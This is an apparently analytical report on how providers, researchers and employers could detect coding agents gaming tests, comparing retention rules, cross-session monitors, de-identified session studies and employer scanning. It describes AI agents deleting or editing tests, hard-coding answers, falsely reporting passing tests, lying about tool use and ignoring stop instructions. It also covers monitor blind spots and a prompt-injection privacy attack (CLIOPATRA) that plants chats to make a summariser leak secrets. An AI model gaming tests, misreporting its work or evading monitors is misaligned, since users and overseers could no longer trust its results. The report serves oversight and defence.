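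Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's data-retention documentation mentions a live classifier for test gaming in customers' sessions. The restrictions described in OpenAI's *Safety checks* concern risky biology and chemistry. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement does include misbehaviour by the model, such as an agent that continues after the user has told it to stop, but in connection with the newer monitoring across interactions.

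OpenAI has also looked for its models' faults in past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed their use for model improvement. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges looked for signs that the user had become unhappy and then for something the model had done to cause it. In one case, a model promised to work in the background and invented reports of progress, which resembles a false claim that tests pass. Because the method relies on the user's later reaction, it can't judge a reply as the model writes it.

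OpenAI also monitors coding agents within the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes adding checks of an agent's whole course of action after a long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. People review the cases that OpenAI's internal monitoring flags. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the system misses in open-ended real work.

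## Monitoring across sessions while the customer holds the data

A monitor can link several requests only if somebody stores them, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers disagreed about who should do so. The dispute was mainly about hackers, but a provider could adapt the resulting systems to look for test gaming.

### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a covered model as one whose capabilities are substantially beyond those of earlier models and create elevated risk if misused. The first two were Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for both, on every platform that offered them. The list now has six models, the latest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on 9 November.

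The rule affected customers with zero data retention (ZDR). It changed nothing for consumer plans or for businesses on standard commercial terms, whose sessions Anthropic already stored. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, an API customer that wants a covered model has to turn on retention for a workspace, a subdivision of its account. That workspace loses ZDR, apparently even for requests to older models, but the customer's other workspaces keep it. Claude Code follows the setting of the workspace it runs in.

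Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, each of which may look unremarkable on its own, in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic also mentions espionage and data extortion campaigns. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), agrees that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. That is a good argument for storing the data somewhere, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic has to store them.

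In June, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told Amazon Bedrock customers to switch on a setting that let Bedrock share their data with model providers, and said that Anthropic required human review as well as retention. InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. Teams that had enabled sharing for a whole account then had to restore the old setting themselves. Fable 5 has since returned to Bedrock.

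The GDPR allows a processor to store data on its customer's instructions, so CX Today overstates the law's limits when it reports that banks, health providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives more convincing reasons, which came from customers. A company that adds another vendor to store its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many companies also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the training and clearance that Anthropic's reviewers lack.

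The same announcement names some of the companies involved. Wells Fargo wanted its logs to stay in an environment it manages, under its own encryption keys. Snowflake, a data platform, had promised its own customers confidentiality. Cognition, which sells an autonomous coding agent, wanted its customers' data and identities to stay within Cognition. Anthropic chose these statements to promote its product, so they are poor evidence that the product works, but they show what the companies had found missing.

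### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's reply

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI presented the system as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) and noted, without naming anyone, that some recent models had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. OpenAI's case for looking across requests was much the same as Anthropic's. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

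On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use ZDR with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later with Fable 5.2, for their own internal business applications. Anthropic can modify or withdraw this arrangement, and it still applies its real-time classifiers.

These customers could therefore use Anthropic's most capable models for months without the monitoring across sessions that Anthropic had called necessary in June. Anthropic presumably thought the risk was acceptable for a short time with businesses it knew. But if stolen credentials are a major worry, exempting even a well-known bank's account may not be safe.

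### How each arrangement handles a session

Suppose the Sacramento firm uses Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic to repair the hospital's booking system. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic stores the prompts and outputs, and automated systems search them for harmful content. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read them. If a system flags a conversation, one of a few approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic records the access in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the conversation after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

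If the firm used Fable through Bedrock or the Google-managed version instead, the stored data would stay with Amazon or Google. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now says that AWS doesn't share retained inputs and outputs with outside model providers, which should reassure customers who objected to the June setting.

With the full set of EFS options, the same session would go through these steps:

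1. The firm sets up storage in its own cloud account and chooses the access rules, audit logging and encryption keys.
2. The prompts and outputs go into that storage. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
3. Automated software reads a rolling window of the stored traffic and looks for patterns across requests.
4. If it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", which here means an alert file rather than the usual sense of a structured argument that a system is safe. The file contains no prompts or responses.
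5. The firm's security team collects the file from its storage or through an API, opens the original session and decides what to do.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that on Bedrock and the Google-managed version the cloud company runs the monitoring, so the process stays within that company's environment. Pogorelec also reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the content, and that nobody uses it to train models or classifiers. But Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a customer could presumably store its own data and still allow human review by Anthropic.

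OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has a similar structure. ZDR customers' content stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores encrypted content and the customer holds the keys. Automated systems examine related interactions together. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the customer. In August, Gogia described this as the customer holding the case while the vendor holds the alert. Anthropic moved towards the same division with its September design.

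If OpenAI restricts the Sacramento firm by mistake, the firm can check its own records and appeal by sending OpenAI relevant information. OpenAI can't look at the session, so if the firm's contract with the hospital forbids disclosure, the firm may find it hard to show that the restriction was a mistake. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe an appeal process. The firm's own staff can dismiss a false alarm, but that might not help if Anthropic separately suspended the account.

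Even when the customer holds the keys, the monitor has to decrypt a session to analyse it, so the customer has to trust that nothing else uses that access. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* discusses technical ways to support that trust, including confidential computing, which isolates data while a processor works on them, and remote attestation, which lets a customer check what software a remote machine is running. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, counts appeals and software updates among the remaining challenges. For example, a customer might approve a monitor that looks for stolen credentials and later find that a new version also judges the work of the customer's developers.

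The table compares the arrangements for business customers.

| | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, with customer keys as an option | The customer, if it chooses this | The customer, when OpenAI stores the content |
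| What reads the content | Automated safety systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What leaves the monitor | Flags for approved reviewers | A Safety Case for the customer, without prompts or responses | A full alert for the customer; category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who reviews a flag | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI decides on enforcement |
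| How a customer appeals | No procedure in the retention rules | No procedure in the announcement | By choosing to share information with OpenAI |

### Whether either system would catch test gaming

Both new designs read related requests together, so they avoid the main blind spots of a live scan, such as a subagent deleting a test in a separate conversation. The customer also still has the session and can check whether a flag was right.

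But neither announcement lists test gaming among the things its system looks for. Anthropic names attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. It also gives "autonomous misbehavior" as one reason for monitoring. Pogorelec reports that EFS can help identify agents that act beyond their users' intentions, such as by exploiting a software vulnerability to enter an internal database. OpenAI's example is an agent that ignores an instruction to stop.

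The general descriptions could include deleting a test without permission, since that also goes beyond what the user intended, but the examples all involve much more obvious dangers. A monitor built to find break-ins would be unlikely to flag a test file that had become 12 lines shorter. It might catch an agent that got around an access control to edit a protected test, because that resembles an attack, but it would probably miss an ordinary hard-coded answer.

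The wording of the 30-day rule is slightly more promising. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said the company kept prompts and outputs "for trust and safety purposes". The current version says "to support our safety work", which could more easily include research on the model's own faults. But the page still justifies retention by the need to detect misuse, so Anthropic would have only a weak basis for searching the Sacramento transcript for deleted tests.

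### Adding test gaming to the signals and the agreement

A provider would first have to add test gaming as a category, with a definition that separates it from legitimate repairs. A bare label such as "test gaming, severe" wouldn't help the Sacramento firm much, because the firm would have to search every session from that day to find the deletion. The alert should also give the form of gaming, the model version and the identifiers of the relevant requests, none of which needs to include code or prompts. File names would also help, but a name like `merger_pricing_test` can reveal confidential business.

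Test gaming usually happens within one task, so this monitor wouldn't need to compare different developers' accounts. It could read only that task's requests, including those from subagents, which would be less intrusive than searching for coordinated attacks.

The agreement would then have to permit this search as well as the search for misuse. For the Sacramento firm, it might say that:

- The monitor may look for edited tests, hard-coded answers and false test reports by the agent.
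- The hospital can exclude particular repositories.
- The provider may not use these flags to penalise the customer, since the fault is the agent's.
- The provider receives totals for each model version, and the customer may send back whether each flag was right.

Pogorelec reports that the stored content isn't used to train classifiers, so Anthropic would have to build its detector from other sessions, such as volunteers' or artificial ones. It couldn't improve the detector with the firm's transcripts unless the agreement changed. If the customer said only whether a result was right or wrong, Anthropic still wouldn't know why the detector had made a mistake.

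Without the clause about totals, the two providers would learn different things. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would receive the category and severity of each flag. Those signals presumably identify the customer, since OpenAI uses them for enforcement. Under EFS, flags go directly to the customer, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it also receives them. Anthropic could run a detector for test gaming across many companies without learning how often its model games tests. On Bedrock, AWS would run the detector, so Anthropic would have to arrange to get the totals from AWS.

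The firm's security team would be the first to learn of a deleted test, but they may not know whether the change was reasonable and would have to pass the alert to the developers. The customer also has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. With the hypothetical error rates used earlier for a live scan, 10,000 sessions a month would produce 278 alerts, of which 80 would be correct. At ten minutes each, checking all 278 would take about 46 hours. A company might reasonably ask for severe cases only, or send the alerts straight to whoever reviews the code.

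The provider also has a conflict of interest when it looks for test gaming. It has a strong reason to find hackers, but every correct alert about test gaming reveals a fault in its own product, and it chooses the alert threshold. The customer can limit this problem by running its own search of the same stored sessions.

Customer-held storage also creates a legal risk for the customer. Under ordinary ZDR the Sacramento firm may have had no central archive of its sessions, but with EFS it has one, which a court could order it to preserve and hand over. Gogia's comment on OpenAI's design, that zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer without removing it, applies here as well.

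### Rollout by December 2026

The phased rollout of EFS began on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Two days later Pogorelec described it as a public beta, available on the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks organisations to apply for access and warns that completing the form doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS itself, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing and moving the data.

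For coding agents, the main uncertainty is whether EFS is available on Claude Enterprise yet. Anthropic promised in September that EFS would support both Claude Enterprise and Claude Code, but Pogorelec's list of available platforms doesn't include Claude Enterprise. A developer who runs Claude Code through an API workspace may therefore have access to EFS before a colleague who signs in through the company's Enterprise plan.

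AWS says that Bedrock customers eligible for EFS will have ZDR until 31 December 2026, after which it will retain all their traffic to these models for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection. AWS describes customer-owned storage and keys as something the programme "plans to enable", although Pogorelec already lists EFS as available on Bedrock. A bank that depends on ZDR should find out before January which description is correct. If its Bedrock account remains set to zero retention, the bank will keep control of its data but lose access to any model that requires storage, because Bedrock will block those requests, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

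OpenAI planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether it has done either, and no public white paper seems to have appeared by early December. Private Safety Processing is only for eligible API and enterprise customers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* points out that consumer ChatGPT plans never had ZDR.

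Anthropic did release a technical white paper with the June rule, on the threats to retained data and the privacy controls around them. Because it predates EFS, it can't settle how the monitor works when the customer holds the data. Several details that a customer or researcher would need are still missing from the public descriptions:

- How often either monitor misses a real problem or raises a false alarm.
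- The complete list of categories, and whether a customer can refuse a new one.
- How long the data must stay in storage under EFS. Europa Press gives 30 days, while The Stack says that customers store the data under their own retention policies.
- What the monitor itself remembers after it has read a session. Even a short summary could reveal proprietary work.
- Whether a provider can combine signals from different customers. An attacker who uses stolen accounts at five companies might look harmless in each company's storage, and a provider that can't add up alerts across customers can't calculate a rate of test gaming either.

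## Studying de-identified sessions from users who allow it

A provider that can't add up results across its business customers can still study users who let it use their sessions to improve its models. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, in broadly the same way:

1. They select sessions by account type and privacy setting.
2. They remove names, account links and other identifiers.
3. A model reads each session and answers fixed questions about it.
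4. They publish only rates, or descriptions of large groups.

Suppose a freelance developer is using Claude Code to build a bakery's online shop, on a personal Max plan with the setting that allows training turned on. One test checks that the shop cancels an order when the bank declines the customer's card. The test fails, and the developer asks the agent to fix it. The developer's setting allows a study to include this session, but using any data about the bakery's customers still requires a separate legal basis.

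### OpenAI's replay of old conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave. The main results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* are based on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed their conversations to be used to improve models. OpenAI excluded business and Codex traffic, its employees' chats, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. Software removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information before the analysis.

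The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. After the release, they tested the forecast by running the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

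Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, and nine concern the model's own conduct. Two of those nine, misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools, resemble a false test report. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for misrepresenting completed work was 281 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 259. The forecast for lying about tools was 198, and the real rate was 207. The previous model's rate for lying about tools was only 65, so a forecast that assumed no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

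The researchers also tested whether the method could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's existing evaluation on difficult prompts was right in 7. With smaller changes included, the method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing evaluation in 16. All of these cases concern disallowed content, such as hate or violence, because the existing evaluation covered nothing else, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well the method predicts deception.

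The best evidence on deception is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI established after release that an automated audit of simulated replies would have found the behaviour beforehand. Predicting its frequency was much harder. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) attributes most of this error to differences between the simulation and the production system. It adds that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

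Coding agents are harder to replay, because a new reply can lead to commands that nobody ran in the original session. OpenAI used about 120,000 Codex sessions from its own employees and had another model supply the results of the commands. That model could look at the original session and past tool results, run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, and read from some network services. A judge then compared real and simulated endings. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the model had none of those aids.

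OpenAI could do this because it had its employees' complete code. For the bakery's shop, Anthropic would have only the files and output that the agent sent. A simulator might then have to invent the test results, which are the main evidence in a study of test gaming.

### Anthropic's grouping of summaries

Anthropic's tool, Clio, studies past sessions without replaying them. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps, which would apply to the bakery session as follows:

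1. Extract. A model reads the session and answers a question such as "what task is the user working on?", leaving out private details. The answer might be "fix a failing payment test in an online shop".
2. Cluster. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Summarise. A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description.
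4. Drop small groups. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Audit. A model reads the remaining descriptions and removes groups that still reveal private information.

In this design a model reads the original conversation, so removing identifiers depends largely on how well the model follows instructions. The method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test, it assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial chats to the correct broad topic.

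Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results. They also report that when Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it skips the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and authorised staff can link results to individual accounts. A user who knows only that a search used Clio therefore can't tell whether it protects their identity.

Anthropic has since used its privacy-preserving tools on Claude Code several times. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API. The company studied the API calls one at a time because it could not reliably link them into sessions. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people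 use Claude”* (2026), the company also analysed about 250,000 sessions for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, all from consumers who had opted in to model improvement.

None of these studies was designed to measure test gaming, and one could count it as success. In the study of expertise, a session counts as a "verified success" if a model judges that the user achieved their goal and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests. If the agent gamed the bakery's payment test convincingly enough, the session could meet both conditions.

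### Whether a summary can separate a gamed test from an honest mock

Programmers often test code with a mock, a stand-in for a real component. In the bakery's test, a legitimate mock would replace the card company and always return "refused". The test could then check, without charging a real card, whether the shop cancels the order. The agent would be gaming the test if it also replaced the shop's own cancellation function with a mock that always reported success, because the test would then pass even if the shop kept the order.

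Clio could easily summarise both sessions as "fix a failing payment test using mocks" and put them in the same group. The group's description couldn't distinguish them, because the extraction step would already have dropped the difference.

A researcher could instead ask the first model a narrower question, such as "did the agent replace the code that the test was meant to check?", and allow only yes, no or can't tell as answers. Software would then count the answers without clustering. This could work because the model's input is the whole session, which shows what the mock replaced. But the result would depend entirely on how well the model classifies individual sessions.

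Anthropic has not shown that Claude judges the model's behaviour in these sessions well enough. Clio's accuracy figures concern the topics of conversations, and Anthropic warns against citing them for judgments about behaviour. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if asked for one. It also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, so it may label a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence" or an ordinary mock "circumventing tests". Anthropic recommends fixed categories for estimating how common something is, and open-ended groups only for learning what each category contains.

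Mistakes are hard to find because researchers can't read the conversations. In a pilot, Anthropic had outside research groups try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. For questions about test gaming, the coding sessions in SWE-chat would be a better trial than WildChat.

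Rare forms of gaming can also disappear. If the agent gamed tests in 1% of 250,000 sessions, there would be 2,500 cases, enough to form groups. But a new trick that appeared in only 20 sessions would not show up if each group needed at least 50. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to protect privacy, which would hide more of these cases.

### Attacks on the summaries and on the code

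Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description contained wording distinctive to that project. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since it identified no person or organisation, but it shows that distinctive technical text can remain in the summaries.

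In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried a more aggressive attack on a local copy of Clio. Their attacker knows a few facts about a person and wants to learn a secret from that person's chat. The attacker submits many chats built from the known facts, so that Clio groups them with the target's chat. The planted chats also contain instructions for the summarising model to reveal the secret. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats, and Clio keeps the group only if the target's chat joins it.

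The researchers hid artificial medical chats among 1,000 real ones and gave the attacker the person's age, gender and one symptom. When Qwen models ran Clio, the attack recovered the person's disease in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. With Claude models, it recovered the disease in 17% of cases, with no wrong answers. The figure for Claude fell to 2% when the collection contained 100,000 chats, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Across all the models tested, Clio's final audit flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease.

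Annamalai and colleagues also tested 100 coding chats in which a user asked for an app and supplied an access key. The attacker knew the company and the type of app, and recovered the key in 56% of the chats. Each chat included a request to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to survive. In the other 44%, the key was missing from the first model's answer, so removing keys before that step would have stopped this attack. Removing keys wouldn't protect secrets without a recognisable format, such as the name of an unreleased product.

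Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult, because an outsider doesn't know a study's question or dates in advance and the planted chats have to be selected in a random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn these details and plant chats. Both arguments have merit, but sampling is a strong defence against an attack on one chosen person. If a study uses one conversation in 100, an attacker has to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat has only a 1% chance of being selected. The danger is greater if a study includes every session from a small population.

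De-identified code may also reveal who wrote it through coding style, if a provider shares the code directly. In 2015, Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used coding style to identify who wrote programs from Google's Code Jam contest, with 94% accuracy among 1,600 programmers. They had other programs by each programmer for comparison, which an attacker may not have. The developer's style may also be less visible in a session because an agent writes much of the new code, but the older files that the agent reads may be entirely the developer's work.

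### Limiting what one session can reveal

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the published result, whatever an attacker already knows. Take two collections of sessions, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra session. A publishing procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results:

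Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of differential privacy with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). When ε is small, any result is almost as likely without a particular session as with it. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose a provider finds test gaming in 300 of 10,000 sessions. If the exact count was 299 before the provider added the bakery session, anyone who sees both counts knows the agent gamed the bakery's test. To prevent this, the provider can add noise to each count from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which makes δ zero. With ε = 1, the published count will be within 3 of the true one about 95% of the time, and one session can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. With ε = 0.1, the count will usually be within 30, and the factor falls to 1.1.

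Even the stronger protection gives a rate between 2.7% and 3.3%, a margin about as wide as the sampling error for 10,000 sessions. Differential privacy therefore reduces the accuracy of an overall rate only slightly. For a group of 20 sessions, however, noise of up to 30 would make the count useless.

This protects one session rather than one person. If the freelancer contributed 40 sessions, those sessions together could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 55, even with ε = 0.1. The provider could limit this by using only one session from each user.

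Written summaries are harder to protect than counts. Liu and colleagues group the conversations with a differentially private method and add noise to the group sizes. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations, so instructions planted in a conversation can't make it repeat an access key.

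The privacy protection removes detail. For example, an honest mock and a gamed test could both produce the keywords "payment", "test" and "mock". *SHIP* (2026) points out another limitation, which is that earlier private methods mostly release counts for each attribute separately. Separate counts of sessions with edited tests and sessions without the user's approval don't show how many sessions fit both descriptions. A provider could avoid this by defining the combination as a single category before counting.

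The evidence on Urania's usefulness is mixed. Google has applied it to users' image prompts, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators preferred its summaries to non-private ones in earlier tests. Annamalai and colleagues emphasise that it covers topics less well. They also tried their attack on a version of Urania with ε = 25 and found that, with Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, down from 100% against Clio. But at ε = 50, the attacker was still always right with Qwen models. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at these settings, since e^25 is about 72 billion, so any protection came from the practical effect of the noise. Kairouz is an author of both papers and so isn't a neutral judge of the two systems.

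### How users who allow research may differ

Users who allow research wouldn't be representative of businesses even with perfect privacy and accurate labels, and their projects probably differ. The bakery's developer can allow research with one setting, but a bank's developers usually work under a contract that excludes it. The bank may have thousands of old tests that must all pass before it accepts a change. An agent working there has more opportunities to game tests, and perhaps more reason to, but there are also more reviewers who might notice. A new personal project may have no tests until the agent writes some, so gaming there might mean writing tests that check almost nothing.

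Sessions also vary with the user's skill. In Anthropic's study of expertise, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 agent actions, and a novice's to about five. More actions give the agent more chances to take a shortcut, but an expert may also specify more precisely what the agent has to check.

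Users also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. If businesses have more experienced developers, their sessions could include fewer approvals in advance and more corrections while the agent works.

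Differences in how vigilant users are could raise one study's estimate and lower another's, depending on the method. A vigilant developer may stop the agent before it deletes a test, which would lower a count of completed deletions. But Sheahan's method starts with conversations in which the user becomes unhappy, so it would find more faults among developers who notice and complain.

Within consumer plans, the privacy setting also affects which users are in the sample. For example, a freelancer who works on a client's confidential code has a good reason to refuse. Collecting more sessions from users who agree reduces random error but doesn't add the users who refuse. A provider can give more weight to sessions that resemble business work in programming language, task or project size, but it can't adjust for differences it hasn't recorded, such as how carefully a team reviews code.

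Comparing two models on the same kind of users is more reliable than estimating a rate for everyone, because much of the bias affects both models equally if the mix of users stays similar. Anthropic made such a comparison possible in the METR study by choosing dates before and after a model release. The comparison could still mislead if the new model behaves well on small personal projects but games the large test suites that businesses use.

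## Scanning by the employer or the developer

A bank that keeps its developers' sessions out of a provider's studies can still search those sessions itself, even if the provider keeps nothing. The bank often has better evidence than the provider because the agent works on the bank's code, usually on the bank's machines. It has the program from before and after the session, the ticket that set the task, and the results of any tests it ran afterwards. The main restrictions come from the bank's duties to its own staff, since records of the agent's actions also show how a developer worked.

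### What the customer's own records contain

According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves each session in plain text on the developer's machine for 30 days by default. It does this under zero data retention (ZDR) too. These files are usually the best single source, because they contain the instruction, the edits, the commands and the final message, and subagents have their own transcripts. But the files can contain passwords and, as Anthropic warns, are not encrypted. An employer that copies every transcript to a central archive may be collecting its own passwords, so it is safer to scan the files where they are, within the 30 days.

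Customers can also set Claude Code to send telemetry (usage records) to a server they run. Anthropic doesn't receive this data. By default, the records contain the length of each prompt, the name of each tool called and whether the call succeeded, but no prompt text, commands or file names. When the agent deletes the Sacramento firm's test for double bookings, the default telemetry records the deletion only as a successful tool call, one among hundreds.

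The customer can add detail in stages. One setting adds commands and file paths but cuts long values at 512 characters, which would truncate many test edits. Another adds file contents and command output to traces, which link each prompt to everything it triggered, including the work of subagents. These traces omit the output of calls that end in an error, which may include the failing test runs most useful to a search, although a separate event can include the error message. The fullest setting exports whole requests and replies, except for the model's extended reasoning, and so creates a second archive of transcripts.

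Compliance exports are another source. Anthropic states that its Compliance API, which can keep transcripts for six years, covers Claude Code on the command line and in the desktop app. OpenAI offers Enterprise and Edu customers a similar service that keeps logs for 30 days, so customers who want them for longer have to download them regularly. OpenAI describes these as ChatGPT workspace logs, so a customer would need to check that they include Codex sessions before relying on them.

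Code-review history contains each line-by-line change and its explanation. A reviewer can use these to find an edited test, and often a hard-coded answer, but not to see which tests the agent ran. Anthropic has a Claude model review proposed changes to the company's code, partly to find mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect. For example, a reviewer could see without the transcript that a change called "fix date parser" alters only the expected date in a test.

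Many companies also rerun the tests on a separate server before they accept a change. The server's log is independent of the agent, so it shows whether a claim that all 41 tests pass is false, and it may show that only 40 ran. But the server normally uses the tests in the submitted change, so a test that the agent edited to make it pass also passes there. With detailed telemetry on, Claude Code records the identifier of each commit (a saved set of changes) it makes, so the company can match the server's result to the session.

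### A minimal search

With these records, an employer can do most of the search without opening a transcript. At the British invoicing company it could work like this:

1. Software compares the code before and after each task and selects the changes that altered existing tests, expected outputs or test settings.
2. A developer who knows the project compares each alteration with the task. The task was to make the parser read the day first, and nothing in it explains why the test now expects 4 March.
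3. Software restores the original tests and runs them against the new code on a clean machine. The date test fails.
4. A person opens only the flagged part of the transcript: the instruction, the test edit, the last test run and the final message. This part shows whether the developer approved the edit and whether the agent disclosed it.

A failure in step 3 proves little without step 2. If the company had switched to American dates, the old test ought to fail.

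Suppose the agent makes 500 changes in a month and 100 of them alter existing tests. The tasks explain 70 of those alterations, and the original tests still pass in 24 of the other 30 cases. That leaves six transcripts for a person to open. These numbers are invented, but the order of the checks matters with any numbers, because the easy, impersonal ones come before anyone reads a colleague's prompts.

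This procedure misses hard-coded answers because the original tests still pass. The employer can catch them more easily than an outside researcher can, because it knows what the program should do and can write another test with a new date. Writing such tests for every change would take too long, but software can first look for values that appear in both the tests and the program, as *TestJack* does. To catch an agent's false report that tests passed, the company needs only the agent's final message and the test server's result for the same commit.

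Developers can run the same checks themselves before they submit their work. Employment law does not apply when the freelancer building the bakery's shop does this. In a company, the check can report a result such as "this session changed one expected value" only to the developer, who can then fix the fault while it is still easy to repair, without a manager seeing the session. This is probably the best place for a small company to start. If the check sends transcripts to an outside model, however, the company has to examine another supplier's terms first.

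### How the agent's actions end up under a developer's name

When a developer signs in with a Claude account, Claude Code includes their email address in its telemetry events. Anthropic explains that the agent has no account of its own in these sessions, so the telemetry attributes the agent's commands and edits to the developer who started the session. A manager who searched the log for deleted tests and sorted the results by name would get a list of developers, even if the agent had deleted every test without asking.

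The log also records whether an edit was accepted, but acceptance doesn't prove that anyone read it. Anthropic reported in February that most of its own staff let Claude Code's edits through automatically. Other telemetry, including lines of code, commits, and active time, is more obviously about the person. Active time counts keyboard use separately from the agent's work. A company that also exports prompts may learn that a developer has a migraine or dislikes a colleague.

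### The law on watching workers

Employees' consent is rarely valid, but under Germany's Federal Data Protection Act it can be valid where the employee gains an advantage or shares the employer's interest. A developer who offers one puzzling session for study could therefore give valid consent. Scanning everyone's sessions needs another legal basis, usually legitimate interests, and must also comply with national employment rules.

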